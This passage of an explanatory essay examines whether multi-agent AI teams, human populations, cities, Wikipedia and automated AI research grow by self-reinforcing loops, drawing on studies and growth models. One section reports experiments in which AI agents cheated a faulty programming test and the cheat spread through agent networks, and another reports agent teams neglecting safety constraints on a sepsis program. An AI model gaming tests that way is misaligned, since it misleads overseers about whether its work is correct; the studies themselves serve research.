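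Agents had to find 20 contradictions planted in a large body of software manuals. One agent found 4% of them, 16 found 29% and 128 found 51%, whereas two older team designs never exceeded 7%. On a web-research test, four agents scored 55.1% when they could read one another's messages, 46.8% when each could read only its own, and 38.0% with no message store. About half of the gain came from sharing. The system also fixed 80% of a set of software faults with about half the tokens that independent agents needed. Qi and colleagues didn't compare the system with one agent that worked for much longer, but these results are good evidence that communication can help beyond allowing more attempts.

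In the largest experiment, *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents, without seeing its code. One agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, a version by 128 agents passed 50.9%, and one by 1,024 agents passed 55.1%. The larger teams used more compute, so one agent with hundreds of times as long might have done as well or better. But the larger teams were faster. A team of 128 passed the 30% mark by the half-hour check, while a team of eight took until the 90-minute check, so sixteen times as many agents cut the time to about a third. This speedup could matter for a takeoff even if it wastes compute, because it shortens the generation time.

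### Failures that single agents don't have

Teams can also fail in ways that speed and accuracy scores don't measure. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams did better than single agents at business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Agents working on narrow sub-tasks overlooked constraints on the whole task.

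To look for the cause, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a manager with eight coders to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap between team and single agent was 3 points, the smallest of the five models.

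Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, where each member leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help, even when agents were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code.

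In an IA network, agents will often work for different users, who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios to compare teams that had one agent per user against a single coordinator serving everybody. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while the team achieved 30%, or 7% if its agents could not send messages. With one OpenAI model, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

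More communication didn't always help. In scenarios where teams booked urgent patients into a full clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. They didn't need direct messages because they could already share notes and a calendar. In shared food orders and travel bookings, a user's special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed the order before reading the request.

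The right remedy depended on the failure:

- **Shared budget:** a lead agent told to rank jobs by value brought teams of four and eight above the coordinator, but not teams of sixteen.
- **Clinic:** clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, and to act on information from relatives, raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator.
- **Group orders:** blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts, compared with 46% for simply trying again. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.

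Networks can spread bad methods as well as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated this way, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, agents could still see the method, and 34% of those who saw it also cheated.

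In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning from an honest agent, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% cheated despite a warning. Cheating also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the next problem. Still, a shared store that promotes popular results could also promote popular cheats unless something outside the group checks the results.

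### People working with AI

Teams of people and AI can also be judged by whether they do better than their stronger member would alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. When people were the stronger partner, as in one study of identifying birds, combining them with AI tended to help. When the AI was stronger, people tended to overrule it in the wrong cases. In one study of spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Teams had better results when creating something than when making a decision.

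Those experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and later trials gave people much better tools. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37, and pairs with AI 0.39. Adding a second person when AI was available barely raised the average quality, but pairs with AI produced more of the very best solutions.

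The measured effect of AI on programmers' speed has changed quickly. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. In METR's follow-up in early 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The true speedup may be larger, because many developers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI.

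These trials support step 1 of the argument, that a system makes its users more capable, but they give less support to the idea that each extra person makes the combined system more capable. As models improve, AI will outperform people on more tasks, and people will add most where they have information it lacks, such as what they want or what happened in their own company.

### When a new subsystem strengthens the whole

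A new agent is worth adding if it improves the result more than giving the same compute to the existing agents would. This is most likely when it has information they lack, makes different mistakes, or can test answers against something outside the group, such as a compiler or a laboratory measurement. Another copy of the same model reading the same material has none of these advantages, though it may still save time. The task also has to split into parts that agents can work on separately, and somebody has to be responsible for the combined result.

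For the user-driven loop, the size of the gain matters as well as its direction. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, going from 16 agents to 128 raised the contradiction score by 73%, while in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, going from 128 to 1,024 raised the pandoc score by 8%. If agents sped up the improvement of their own network by the same amounts, β, the contribution of extra members, would be about 0.26 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. With the invented φ of 0.6 from the worked example, growth would be faster than exponential only if each 1% rise in quality brought in more than 1.5% more agents in the first case, or about 11% more in the second. Test scores are a crude measure of capability, but neither experiment suggests that adding agents would be enough on its own to produce such growth.

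Subsystems that make other members more useful have better prospects. A proof checker picks out the few correct proofs from a thousand unreliable attempts, and a good search tool lets agents use work they would otherwise repeat. When Qi and colleagues removed citations from their search ranking, the web-research score of eight agents fell from 60.0% to 40.8%. This lowered the score more than removing half of the agents would have.

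## What happened when human networks grew

The human population, cities and Wikipedia have all grown through loops like the one in the argument. People produced ideas, wealth or articles, which supported or attracted more people. Each has a long enough record to check whether its growth kept accelerating and, if not, what slowed it.

### More people, more ideas

A wheel costs the same to invent whether a hundred people use it or a billion. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of world history on this fact. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. If A is the level of technology and N is the population, then

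(dA/dt) / A = gN

The left-hand side is the percentage rate at which technology improves, and g is each person's research productivity. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

The other half of the loop runs from ideas to people. Kremer assumed that for most of history the population grew until there were so many people on the same land that income fell to a bare minimum. Better technology lets the land support more people at that minimum. If land accounts for a share s of output, N is proportional to A^(1/s). With s at one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, doubling technology supports eight times as many people. Combining the two halves gives

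(dN/dt) / N = (g/s)N

The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. In the model of users and quality, this corresponds to α = 3, β = 1 and φ = 1, so the growth exponent for technology is 4, far above the threshold of 1.

Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. In his simplest fit, the growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for every billion people, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The last column of the table multiplies the population in billions by 0.524.

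| Year | Population | Estimated growth per year | Growth implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Kremer also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which could no longer share ideas after rising seas separated them at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions, which had probably also started with more people, had more advanced technology. Kremer puts the odds of the four regions falling in this order by chance at 1 in 24. The Tasmanians had even lost the ability to make bone tools. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and Kremer's model fits them only loosely.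 When he set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it gave the Americas about a sixth of their estimated density.

Most of Kremer's population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* calls the atlas's figures for years before 1500 "little more than guesses" for most countries. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, which could build a link between technology and population into the data. Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He found the same relationship in three other sets of estimates, and he argued that random errors would tend to hide the relationship, not create it. But errors that come from a historian's theory of the economy aren't random.

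We don't need exact figures to see that population growth has broadly accelerated. If a population of four million had grown by just 0.1% a year for ten thousand years, it would have reached about 88 billion, so growth must have been much slower for most of that time than it has been since 1800. The evidence that the growth rate was proportional to the population is weaker.

### Why population growth stopped accelerating

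World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, although the population was larger than ever. The population took about 44 years to double from two billion to four billion, and about 48 years to double again.

Kremer's explanation is that technology eventually improved faster than people could have children, so income per person rose. Richer people then had fewer children, partly because their time was worth more and they spent longer in education. As a result, better technology no longer led to more people. This explanation doesn't depend on a shortage of food or ideas.

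He estimated the strength of each link by combining the long-run pattern with modern growth rates of 2% a year for technology and 1% for population, which gave β = 1.2 and φ = 0.4. While population still followed technology, with α = 3, the growth exponent was 3 × 1.2 + 0.4 = 4. With α at zero, the exponent is only 0.4, so technology's percentage growth rate would keep falling if the population stayed constant.

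Even with a growth exponent of 4, the human population took hundreds of thousands of years to grow from a few hundred thousand to a billion, because each person had few ideas and children take many years to grow up.

### Do larger cities run away from smaller ones?

Cities could in principle run the loop faster, because people can move to one without waiting for a new generation to grow up. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes using the formula

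Y = cN^b

where Y is a city's total of something, such as wages, N is its population, and c and b are constants. If b is above 1, the total rises faster than the population. *Wandering in cities* (2015) lists their values for the United States as 1.27 for new patents, 1.12 for wages and 1.01 for employment. A city with twice as many people would therefore have about 21% more patents and 9% more wages per person, but hardly any more jobs per person.

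Bettencourt and colleagues predicted that a city could have runaway growth if its output rises faster than its population. In their model, a city uses its output to maintain itself and to grow, and under that condition the equation gives an infinite population at a finite date. A real city would run short of resources first and then stagnate or collapse, unless a major innovation reset the conditions for growth. To keep growing, the city would need such innovations at shorter and shorter intervals.

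With an exponent of 1.12, the acceleration would be slight. Ignoring upkeep, each doubling of the population would take 92% as long as the one before. A city growing by 2% a year would take about 33 years to double and would become infinite after about 400 years.

The largest American cities haven't grown like this. *The Faster Growth of Larger, Less Crowded Locations* (2018) fitted a curve to population growth since 2000, which peaked at 1.1% a year in places with about three million people and fell to 0.5% at the size of Los Angeles and 0.2% at the size of New York. As a city grows, housing gets more expensive and commutes get longer, which offsets much of what newcomers gain in wages. Research also falls behind in the largest cities. Nomaler, Frenken and Heimeriks (2014) found in *On Scaling of Scientific Knowledge Production in U.S. Metropolitan Areas* that larger cities generally publish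 more scientific papers per person, but that the largest publish far fewer than this trend would predict.

### What a bigger city adds

Higher wages in large cities don't necessarily mean that the cities make people more productive. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, 2024) found that average wages in American cities in 2020 were 4% higher for each doubling of city size, but pointed out that productive people may prefer to live near one another. Large American cities also had more patents per person, but according to *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017), earlier research found that this was because a larger share of their residents were inventors, not because each inventor produced more. In England and Wales, total income rose only in proportion to city size.

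Comparing cities with each other also can't show what happens as one of them grows. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) examines 19 cities whose built-up areas grew roughly in proportion to their populations. Comparing them at a single date gave an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 for area against population, which would wrongly suggest that each city became denser as it grew. For American wages, comparing cities in 2006 gave an exponent of 1.13, while following individual cities from 1969 to 2015 gave an average of 4 to 5. The second figure is probably so high because wages rose almost everywhere, whether or not a city grew.

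Turner and Weil (2025), in *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?*, asked how much lower American output would have been in 2010 if no city had exceeded a certain size since 1900. To isolate the effect of size, they assumed that a city above the limit kept its people, skills and location but had only the size advantages of a city at the limit. In their calculation, this made production less efficient and slowed invention, which reduced the technology available to the whole country.

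| Limit on city size | Loss from less efficient production | Loss of technology | Total loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 16% | under 6% | about 20% |

The last total multiplies the two effects together, as Turner and Weil did for the higher limit. With the largest plausible size effects, a limit of one million would have reduced output by 22% instead of 8%. Output per person actually rose about sixfold over the period, or 1.66% a year. With Turner and Weil's preferred figures, the limit of one million would have reduced that growth to 1.58% a year.

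The effect on technology is small for two reasons. First, a study that followed individual inventors found that doubling the number of inventors in a local field made each one only about 4% more productive, even though patents per person rise by about 33% in the raw data when city size doubles. Second, slower research early in the century would have left easier discoveries for later researchers. Without those easier discoveries, the loss of technology under the higher limit would have been 8% instead of 2%.

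Turner and Weil may have missed some benefits of large cities. A few places may be unusually good sites for a city, and a strict limit would have kept most people out of them. The advantages of size also seem to be increasing. The exponent for patents rose from 1.11 in 1900 to 1.41 in 2010. Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh found in *Urban-Biased Growth* that the link between wages and population density in American cities has nearly doubled in strength since 1980, entirely because of large business-services firms that use a lot of information technology. Computers may therefore have made it more valuable for people to work near one another.

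Still, when a city grows by attracting talented people from elsewhere, it gains much more than the country does. Similarly, if a million skilled programmers switch from one AI assistant to another, the second company gains a million contributors, but the total number in the world stays the same.

### Hanson's "city-ularity"

Hanson had doubted that a company like UberTool could take over the economy, and he made a similar argument about cities in *Is The City-ularity Near?* He noted that by one estimate the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people want to be near the other people there. He then imagined that someone discovered a deep theory of how cities create this value and used it to design a much better city. Making one part of the city more efficient would attract more people, and improving the other parts would then bring larger gains. The designers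 could spend their profits on better theories and still better cities until they were rich enough to conquer everyone else.

Hanson doesn't expect this to happen, because cities work well mainly through "getting lots of details right". New technology improves them gradually, and every change has costs. Building a new city from scratch avoids some of those costs, but the designers would have to know in advance which changes were good. He thinks minds, like cities, have so many interdependent parts that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole successfully.

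Part of this comparison is weaker for software. Developers can copy a better program, but a better street plan for New York does little for Chicago, where the buildings and roads are already in place. Developers also need less certainty before making a change because, unlike city planners, they can try a hundred versions on separate copies and keep the one that works best. Cursor's makers do this on a smaller scale.

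However, a person or an AI still has to find each improvement, and a change that helps one part of a program can damage another. Software experiments take few resources, which speeds up this search, so software should improve faster than cities do, but not necessarily all at once.

Copying also makes it harder for one developer to take over, because rivals can often reproduce a new method within months. Cities are different, since a rival city cannot copy the millions of people who make New York valuable.

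### Wikipedia

Wikipedia, the volunteer-written online encyclopedia, started in 2001 and seemed to have a strong feedback loop. Articles attracted readers, some readers became editors, and the editors wrote more articles. Several early researchers described its growth as exponential. *The Singularity is Not Near*, a 2009 paper by Suh, Convertino and colleagues, showed that this growth had ended. The number of people editing the English version each month peaked at 820,532 in March 2007, then fluctuated between about 650,000 and 810,000. The number of edits also stopped growing.

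Suh and colleagues suggested four causes. Volunteers had already written most of the easy articles, and the remaining topics needed more time or expertise. Coordinating the work and debating the rules took more effort. The editing tools may not have been good enough for a project of that size. Established editors also increasingly rejected other people's contributions. The share of edits, not counting vandalism, that other editors undid rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 5.8% in 2008.

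Newcomers and occasional editors had the most difficulty. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Approaches Its Limits* quotes figures from Ed Chi, one of the researchers. By October 2008, other editors reverted about 25% of edits by people who made only one a month. For people who made two to nine a month, the rate rose from 5% in 2004 to 15%. For the most active editors, it stayed at about 1%. Chi warned that these figures don't prove that rejection caused the slowdown, since occasional editors may also make more mistakes.

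Later research supports the idea that rejection drove useful people away. In 2013, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues argued that the methods Wikipedia introduced to cope with its growth had damaged that growth. The semi-automatic tools that editors used to remove bad edits quickly also discouraged well-meaning newcomers. The rules had also become harder to change, particularly for new editors. Other researchers have suggested that an image of Wikipedia's editors as obsessive put some people off.

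It is not entirely clear when Wikipedia's growth changed. *A Two-Phase Model for Wikipedia Growth* (Stolfi, 2009) found that the growth pattern for articles changed around January 2006, more than a year before the number of editors peaked. Wikipedia had stopped letting unregistered users create articles in December 2005, which might be part of the reason.

Losing occasional editors did less damage than one would expect from how many there were, because the roughly 1% of editors who made at least 100 edits a month made about 55% of the edits. The most active editors, those with more than 1,000 edits a month, averaged 1,740 a month in 2005 and 2,095 in 2008. A million extra users may therefore add little to a system if hardly any of them become regular contributors.

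Wikipedia kept growing after 2009, but no longer exponentially. Its volunteers had fitted S-shaped curves that levelled off at 3 to 4 million English articles. Those forecasts were much too low. The English version passed 7 million articles in May 2025, up from 2.8 million at the time of Suh and colleagues' study. It added an average of about 260,000 articles a year, and at that pace the next doubling would take 27 years.

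AI may now be weakening the loop at another point. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than a year earlier. It thought this was partly because search engines and chatbots answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's own articles. People who get their answers this way still benefit from the articles, but they are unlikely to start editing a site they never visit.

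### More researchers for the same progress

Wikipedia's shortage of easy topics has a counterpart in research as a whole. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured it in 2020, and Turner and Weil use their equation:

(dA/dt) / A = aS^λ A^(−δ)

S is the amount of research effort, and a sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent δ (delta) measures how much harder technology becomes to improve as it advances. Assuming λ is 1, Bloom and his co-authors estimate δ at 3.1.

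To keep technology improving by the same percentage each year, research effort then has to rise in proportion to A^3.1, where A is the level of technology. Each time technology doubles, maintaining that growth rate requires about 8.6 times as much research per year. Measured US productivity grew by about 1.4% a year between 1900 and 2010. At that rate, research effort would have to grow by about 4.5% a year, doubling every 16 years, just to keep progress from slowing.

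Patents show a similar pattern for part of the century. Between 1910 and 1960, the effective number of American researchers rose more than eightfold, while patent applications by US residents stayed around 30,000 a year. But patents are an unreliable measure of progress, because the number granted rose more than fivefold between 1980 and 2020 without a corresponding jump in productivity growth.

In the model of users and quality, a δ of 3.1 means that φ is −2.1. If β is 1, growth is faster than exponential only if each 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by more than 3.1%. If researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so that λ is 0.75, the estimate of δ falls to 2.4, but the required increase in research effort is almost the same, at 3.2%.

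Kremer's φ of 0.4 looks much more favourable because he counted everyone as a potential inventor. The population grew slowly, so each person appeared to achieve a lot. Bloom and his co-authors counted research effort, which grew much faster because a rising share of people and money went into research. Their measure is more useful for judging a network in which only some members contribute.

The share of workers who do research can't rise forever. If one worker in a hundred does research and the workforce doesn't grow, the number of researchers can double fewer than seven times before every worker is a researcher. At one doubling every 16 years, that would take a little over a century.

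## AI systems that improve AI, with and without more users

The number of human researchers can grow only as fast as people train for the work and find paid positions, but a developer with spare chips can start another copy of an AI system in minutes. If the copies can do AI research, the workforce can grow without new people, and the improvements the copies find make the next ones better or cheaper to run. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

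### How the loop runs inside one company

One pass through the loop has four steps.

1. A developer trains a model and, before releasing it, puts many copies to work on research.
2. The copies write code, suggest changes to the training method, run experiments and interpret the results.
3. The developer uses the best changes to train the next model or to improve the current one.
4. The improved model does better research, or does the same research with less compute, so that more copies fit on the same chips.

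None of these steps requires a customer or a released product. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their newest systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Companies also have good reasons to automate their own research before other work, because the research is digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and the companies have detailed records of how their staff do it.

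Companies have already automated part of the work of improving AI. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures don't translate directly into faster research, because the work that AI doesn't speed up takes as long as before.

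AI systems could form a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the few thousand people who do this work at leading companies. Chan and colleagues say the result could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, much of which now serves customers.

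### Three types of intelligence explosion

In March 2025 Forethought described three types of intelligence explosion, which differ in how much of AI development is taken over by AI systems. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra chips, so an algorithm that needs half as much calculation doubles effective compute.

| Type | What AI automates | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
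|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | The same, plus chip design | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | The same, plus building and running chip factories | Years, to build factories | 90% | 10^23-fold, using energy on Earth |

The chances assume AI has taken over all the work in the second column, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They rise down the table, from the fastest loop to the slowest, because the slower loops have stronger returns. Forethought cites an estimate that doubling the thinking that goes into AI software doubles its quality 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, doubling all research inputs has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though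 doubling only the thinking would achieve less. In chip production, twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories.

Estimates of possible growth are very speculative. For software, Forethought assumes that the first system as able as a top human expert will need 10^29 calculations to train. A person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24, which suggests room for a 100,000-fold improvement before software matches the brain's efficiency. Forethought then guesses that algorithms could become ten million times more efficient than the brain.

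The types could also follow one another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold gain, and the chip loops take over later. In another, the software and chip design loops are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves. A full-stack explosion then begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. Users would matter more in the second scenario because their spending would help pay for the factories.

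### The condition for a software explosion

The equation that Bloom and his co-authors used for research in general also works for AI software:

(dA/dt) / A = aS^λ A^(−δ)

Here A is the quality of the software, S is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and δ measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − δ), which rises over time if λ > δ. Chan and colleagues write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/δ.

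Bloom's estimates give an r of about 0.3 for the economy as a whole. It appears to be much higher in AI research. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. These estimates are very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.38 to 2.7 in one area. Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and δ = 1.01. In the model of users and quality, this corresponds to α = 1, β = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, so the growth exponent p is 1.39.

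With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues put the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is about the recent pace. Progress would then be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Tom Davidson of Forethought was more cautious in a separate forecast reported by 80,000 Hours. He thought it most likely that AI would compress three years of progress into one, and possible that it would compress ten.

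One reason to doubt the 17-month figure is that software quality would be doubling in about two weeks by the ninth doubling, while training a leading model can take three months or more. To keep that pace, companies would have to shorten training drastically or get most of the gains from quicker changes to existing models.

A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated one another's work. A more likely explanation for such a high λ is that researchers also had more and more chips during the years Ho and Whitfill studied. If λ were half as large and r stayed the same, progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

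Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a related criticism of standard models, which assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion. In practice, research has to be split into tasks that people or machines can do at the same time, and the results then have to be combined. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but possibly a later one.

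The number of researchers is also a poor measure of their quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that in the usual model, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore treats the share of research tasks AI can do separately from how efficiently AI does them. An explosion could then be harder or easier than the usual model implies, because a million copies of a model might never have a crucial idea, while a more capable model might contribute far more than its number of copies suggests.

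### When one field of research helps another

Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a growth model with several research sectors connected in this way. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research.

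The condition for explosive growth uses a table of numbers, or matrix, called M. Cunningham and colleagues define its entries as elasticities:

M_ij = the percentage rise in the speed of improvement of i when j rises by 1%

Here i and j can be technologies or stocks of something that accumulates, such as chips. Growth accelerates by itself when the largest eigenvalue of M is above 1. This eigenvalue roughly measures the combined strength of all the loops, including those that pass through several sectors.

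With two sectors, the condition is easier to see. Suppose that neither can accelerate alone, so M_11 and M_22 are both below 1. Together they can still accelerate if

M_12 × M_21 > (1 − M_11)(1 − M_22)

The left side is the strength of the loop between the sectors, and the right side multiplies the amounts by which each sector's effect on its own progress falls short of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up further software progress by 0.8%, and that the figure for chips is 0.7%. The right side is then (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06. If a 1% improvement in each sector also speeds up the other by 0.2%, the left side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and growth slows down. If that figure is 0.3%, the left side is 0.09, and growth becomes explosive.

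Davidson and colleagues then ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors, the simulation reached infinite values within six years. This happened even with some tasks that AI could not do, provided that automation advanced fast enough.

Six years is longer than a rapid takeoff, but most of this kind of growth comes near the end, so the last few years could still qualify as one. The simulation shows that a little automation outside software may be enough if AI fully automates software research, but it doesn't show that AI will do so, which is the more disputed step.

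### Where revenue, chips and data enter

Cunningham and colleagues first analyse the software loop alone, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point on this index.

Their calculation has three steps.

1. In recent years, the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into research have both roughly tripled each year. Each further doubling of efficiency therefore seems to require a doubling of effort.
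2. Doubling efficiency should raise the index about as much as doubling training compute does, which is by about 4.5 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to make AI useful enough to double research effort again. This means a rise of roughly 15% for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so productivity had risen by about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required engineers to become more than nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. However, Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more to productivity than earlier points did.

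Users enter the model through revenue. Better AI earns more money, and the developer can spend it on chips and data that make the next model better. It can also buy chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of these routes to the strength of the software loop, and progress accelerates by itself if

software loop + revenue spent on training + revenue spent on research > 1

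They have not yet estimated the two revenue terms, but a rough calculation is possible. The software loop has a strength of about 0.6, since 9% is 0.6 of the 15% threshold. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the index rose by about 14 points a year, so each point came with about 8% more revenue. If spending on chips and data rose in proportion to revenue, the two revenue terms would add about 0.8, assuming that chips make up two-thirds of research costs and leaving out the benefit of data. But chip supply probably rises by a smaller percentage than revenue. If 1% more revenue brings 0.6% more computing power, as estimated earlier, the two terms would add about 0.5.

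The total is then about 1.1, just above the threshold. If engineers had become only twice as productive instead of four times, it would be about 0.8. Part of the revenue growth came from people still discovering existing products, not from better models, and accounting for this would lower both totals. Money from users might therefore determine whether AI progress accelerates by itself, but nobody can yet tell whether it will.

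Revenue would not make the acceleration quick. Cunningham and colleagues left it out of their calculation partly because the economic loops are slower, and turning payments into chips and then into a better model takes about two years. The formula gives only the direction in which growth rates would eventually move.

### What the evidence from 2026 measures

In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments. Twenty models and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended problems typical of leading AI research, with at least two experts on each problem. The AI systems designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent did the programming each time. A researcher who matched the best expert's score with half the experimental compute counted as twice as good.

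By this measure, the best models' results had doubled about every three months (plausibly 1.7 to 5) since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This skill multiplies the compute a company has for experiments, so doubling the skill helps as much as doubling the chips available for them.

This is good evidence on one part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance, so they did not test whether AI can tell which problems are worth solving. Anthropic built a test that comes closer to measuring this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. An answer counts as correct if it matches the proposal that experienced researchers judged better. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those judgements only about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so this kind of judgement is hard to score. The proposals all came from an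 AI system and concerned safety, so results on this test may not apply to ideas for making models more capable.

Other results from inside the companies are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though the benefit may not have grown as much. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that OpenAI's researchers could complete in hours or days.

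Forecasts of what comes next vary widely. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues project that if this trend continues, AI could carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

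These forecasts are about different events, and Clark works for one of the companies trying to automate AI research. Even if an AI system could build its own successor, r could still be 1 or lower.

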